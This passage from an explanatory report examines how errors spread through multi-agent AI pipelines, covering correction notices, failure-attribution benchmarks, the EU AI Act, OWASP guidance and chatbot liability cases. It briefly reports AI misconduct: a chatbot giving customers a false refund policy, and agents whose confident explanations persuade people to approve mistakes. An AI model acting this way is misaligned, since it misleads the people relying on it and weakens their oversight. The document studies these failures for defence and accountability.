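If a reviewer finds the error after the report has gone out, correcting the report may not be enough, because other systems may have used the figure. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes the underlying difficulty. A model's predictions often go into files, logs or services that other teams can read, and some of those teams build systems on them without telling the model's owners. Sculley and colleagues call these systems undeclared consumers. Any change to the model, even an improvement,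 can affect them, and the owners may not know until something goes wrong.

The same paper describes correction cascades. A team that needs slightly different output from an existing model may build a second model to adjust it, and another team may then adjust the second model's output. Improving the first model can then make the later results worse. A simple rule can have the same effect. Suppose the research agent always leaves out a subsidiary with revenue of €20 million, and the analyst agent's developer adds €20 million to compensate. If someone then fixes the research agent, the analyst's total will be €20 million too high.

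A product recall works because the manufacturer can identify a faulty batch and the shops that received it. To recall the €408 million figure, the company would similarly need logs of which later outputs, such as the 11.8% margin, depended on it. Each output would need a version number, so that a notice could withdraw version 3 of the report and recipients could tell whether they held that version. The company would also need a list of recipients, and they would need a duty to act on the notice and pass it on.

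Missing names on that list matter more with each handoff. If every system knows a share r of its direct recipients and forwards the notice to all of them, a system k handoffs away receives it with probability

r^k

when there is only one route to it. With r at 90%, a notice reaches 66% of systems four handoffs away. With r at 70%, it reaches only 24%. Sculley and colleagues suggest access restrictions, which make r larger by forcing consumers to identify themselves. That doesn't work for a public web page, whose publisher can do little more than post a correction where later visitors will see it.

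*AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, comes closest to a recall procedure in current guidance. When a check detects a hallucination, the system should flag all memory entries that the agent wrote in that session for rechecking before other agents use them, and warn all agents in the workflow. AWS's memory service marks outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, which leaves a record for investigators.

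Flagging the whole session is blunt but sensible. If an agent wrote 50 entries and one was false, the system has to recheck 49 good entries, but it doesn't have to trace which others depended on the false one. However, the broadcast reaches only agents connected to it, so an undeclared consumer that copied the entry last week won't receive it.

### Tracing an error to its origin

A recall also depends on finding where the error began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts identified the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked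 language models to name the agent and step responsible.

Later studies improved the methods and made the tests harder. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which earlier steps each step drew information from before it chose the decisive one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete logs and software to rerun them. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps, compared with an average of 22 in Who&When.

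| Test | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best 2025 methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Complete logs and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Some of the progress on Who&When comes from better models. When Deng and colleagues reran the three original methods on 2026 models, the best of them found the exact step 31.5% to 37.5% of the time. DeFA reached 80.3% on part of a newer, easier test, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the test's builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Simply asking a model to read the whole log at once found the right step about 70% of the time.

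On long, natural failures, even scores for naming the responsible role are less impressive than they look. In LongRCA Bench, always choosing the most common role in each group of tasks would be right 40.3% of the time. The problem is worse for scores for finding the step in Naagarajan and Streif's data, where always naming the last step of a run was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most failures were cases of giving up, which are labeled near the end by convention. Rerunning the task could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures.

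People also often disagree about the origin of a failure. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA Bench failure, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Agreement was much higher on the customer-service tasks in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On long coding tasks, kappa was 0.674, even after the researchers removed the 24 cases, out of 110, in which no two of the three annotators agreed.

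Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error's origin. LongRCA Bench assigns an error to the step that introduced it, so the research agent would be responsible for the €408 million figure. Chen and colleagues assign it to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch it and still could have. Under their rule, the editor agent would be responsible if its role included checking figures against the filing. A developer deciding what to repair may prefer the second rule, but a recall has to start from the research agent because everything that used its figure is suspect.

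Errors are easier to trace with complete logs. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, a model found the exact step 30% of the time with complete logs, but only 17% of the time when the logs omitted each agent's inputs and the description of the system. If a log shows only what each agent wrote, a reader can't tell whether the analyst misread the revenue or received the wrong figure.

### Binding duties and advice

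The EU AI Act makes some of these measures legal duties, but its main requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. A pipeline that writes reports on companies would probably fall outside that category.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Article 14 requires a design that lets those people ignore or reverse an output and helps them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The experiments above give some reason to doubt that last measure, since feeling alert did not enable programmers to find silent defects.

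Article 15 addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, but only for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. An agent that saves the €408 million figure and reads it next year has changed its inputs but not its model, so whether it "continues to learn" is debatable. The provision seems even less suited to a false claim that one company's system publishes and another company's retrieves.

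The Act also requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that does not comply with the rules, and to inform the organisations that use it. This requirement covers the system, not its outputs, so it creates no general duty to tell everyone who received the €408 million figure that it was wrong.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

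The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary Generative AI Profile in July 2024. The profile lists twelve risks, including hallucination, which it calls "confabulation", and poorly traceable components from other suppliers. Its suggested actions include checking the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use.

The security organisation OWASP addresses spreading errors more directly. Its December 2025 list of ten major risks for AI agents, to which more than 100 experts contributed, includes "Cascading Failures" as entry ASI08 (OWASP, 2025). An early draft by Henderson and Nagpal, in *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, names hallucination as one possible starting point, alongside malicious input, a corrupted tool and compromised memory. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) summarises the published entry as a single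 error or false signal that spreads through connected agents and does more damage as it goes. Another entry on the OWASP list covers agents whose confident explanations persuade people to approve mistakes.

The list is voluntary guidance. AWS's page is also advice, and AWS sells the services it recommends. The page gives no test results, but some of its recommendations resemble measures that researchers have tested.

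| Measure | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check claims before storing or passing them on | AWS | Similar checks stopped many planted errors |
| Keep detailed logs | EU AI Act, AWS | Complete logs improved tracing, but nobody tested a recall |
| Put a person in charge of oversight | EU AI Act | People often missed plausible errors |
| Stop an agent's output after an alarm | AWS | Blocking worked in experiments with planted claims |
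| Warn agents that already used the claim | AWS | No test results |

The last row describes the most important gap for a recall. It would be easy to design a test in which researchers plant a false figure, let several agents build on it, send a correction and count how many conclusions change. The same caution applies to vendors' descriptions of OWASP's advice as to AWS. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, for example, recommends isolating agents and adding circuit breakers, which stop work from being passed on after a fault, and the company sells both.

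### Who is responsible when several parties contributed

The company that supplied the research agent's model, the developer who built the pipeline and the person who published the report could each have prevented the revenue error. A better model might have read the digits correctly, the developer could have given the editor agent the filing, and the publisher could have checked the revenue figure. Tracing the error to the research agent doesn't settle which of them should pay for the damage.

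A tribunal in British Columbia decided a simpler case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Its answer linked to another page on the site, where the airline stated that it did not allow applications after travel.

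Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

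The decision concerns a small claim and does not bind other courts. It also doesn't consider whether the chatbot's provider should share the cost with the integrator. But it shows why a link to the correct source may not protect a company that gives a false answer. Few participants in the experiment with Theta clicked on sources either.

Courts have taken a different approach to lawyers who filed invented cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the appeals court fined the attorney, not the maker of any AI tool, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they cite. In both cases, responsibility came from a duty to someone else. An airline must give its customers accurate information about fares, and a lawyer must cite real precedents to the court, regardless of which program made the mistake.

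The EU AI Act settles some overlapping responsibilities in advance. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it or gives an existing system a new high-risk purpose can take on the original provider's duties. The Act also requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Companies outside the high-risk rules could use similar contracts to settle who keeps the logs, who pays for an investigation and who must warn recipients.

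Such contracts should also cover the software that connects the agents. In 26 of the 58 failures in the Who&When test that came from one carefully built system, Wang and colleagues found that a model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The test's human annotators blamed a different agent for most of these failures, although the fault lay in the interaction between the provider's filter and the developer's code.
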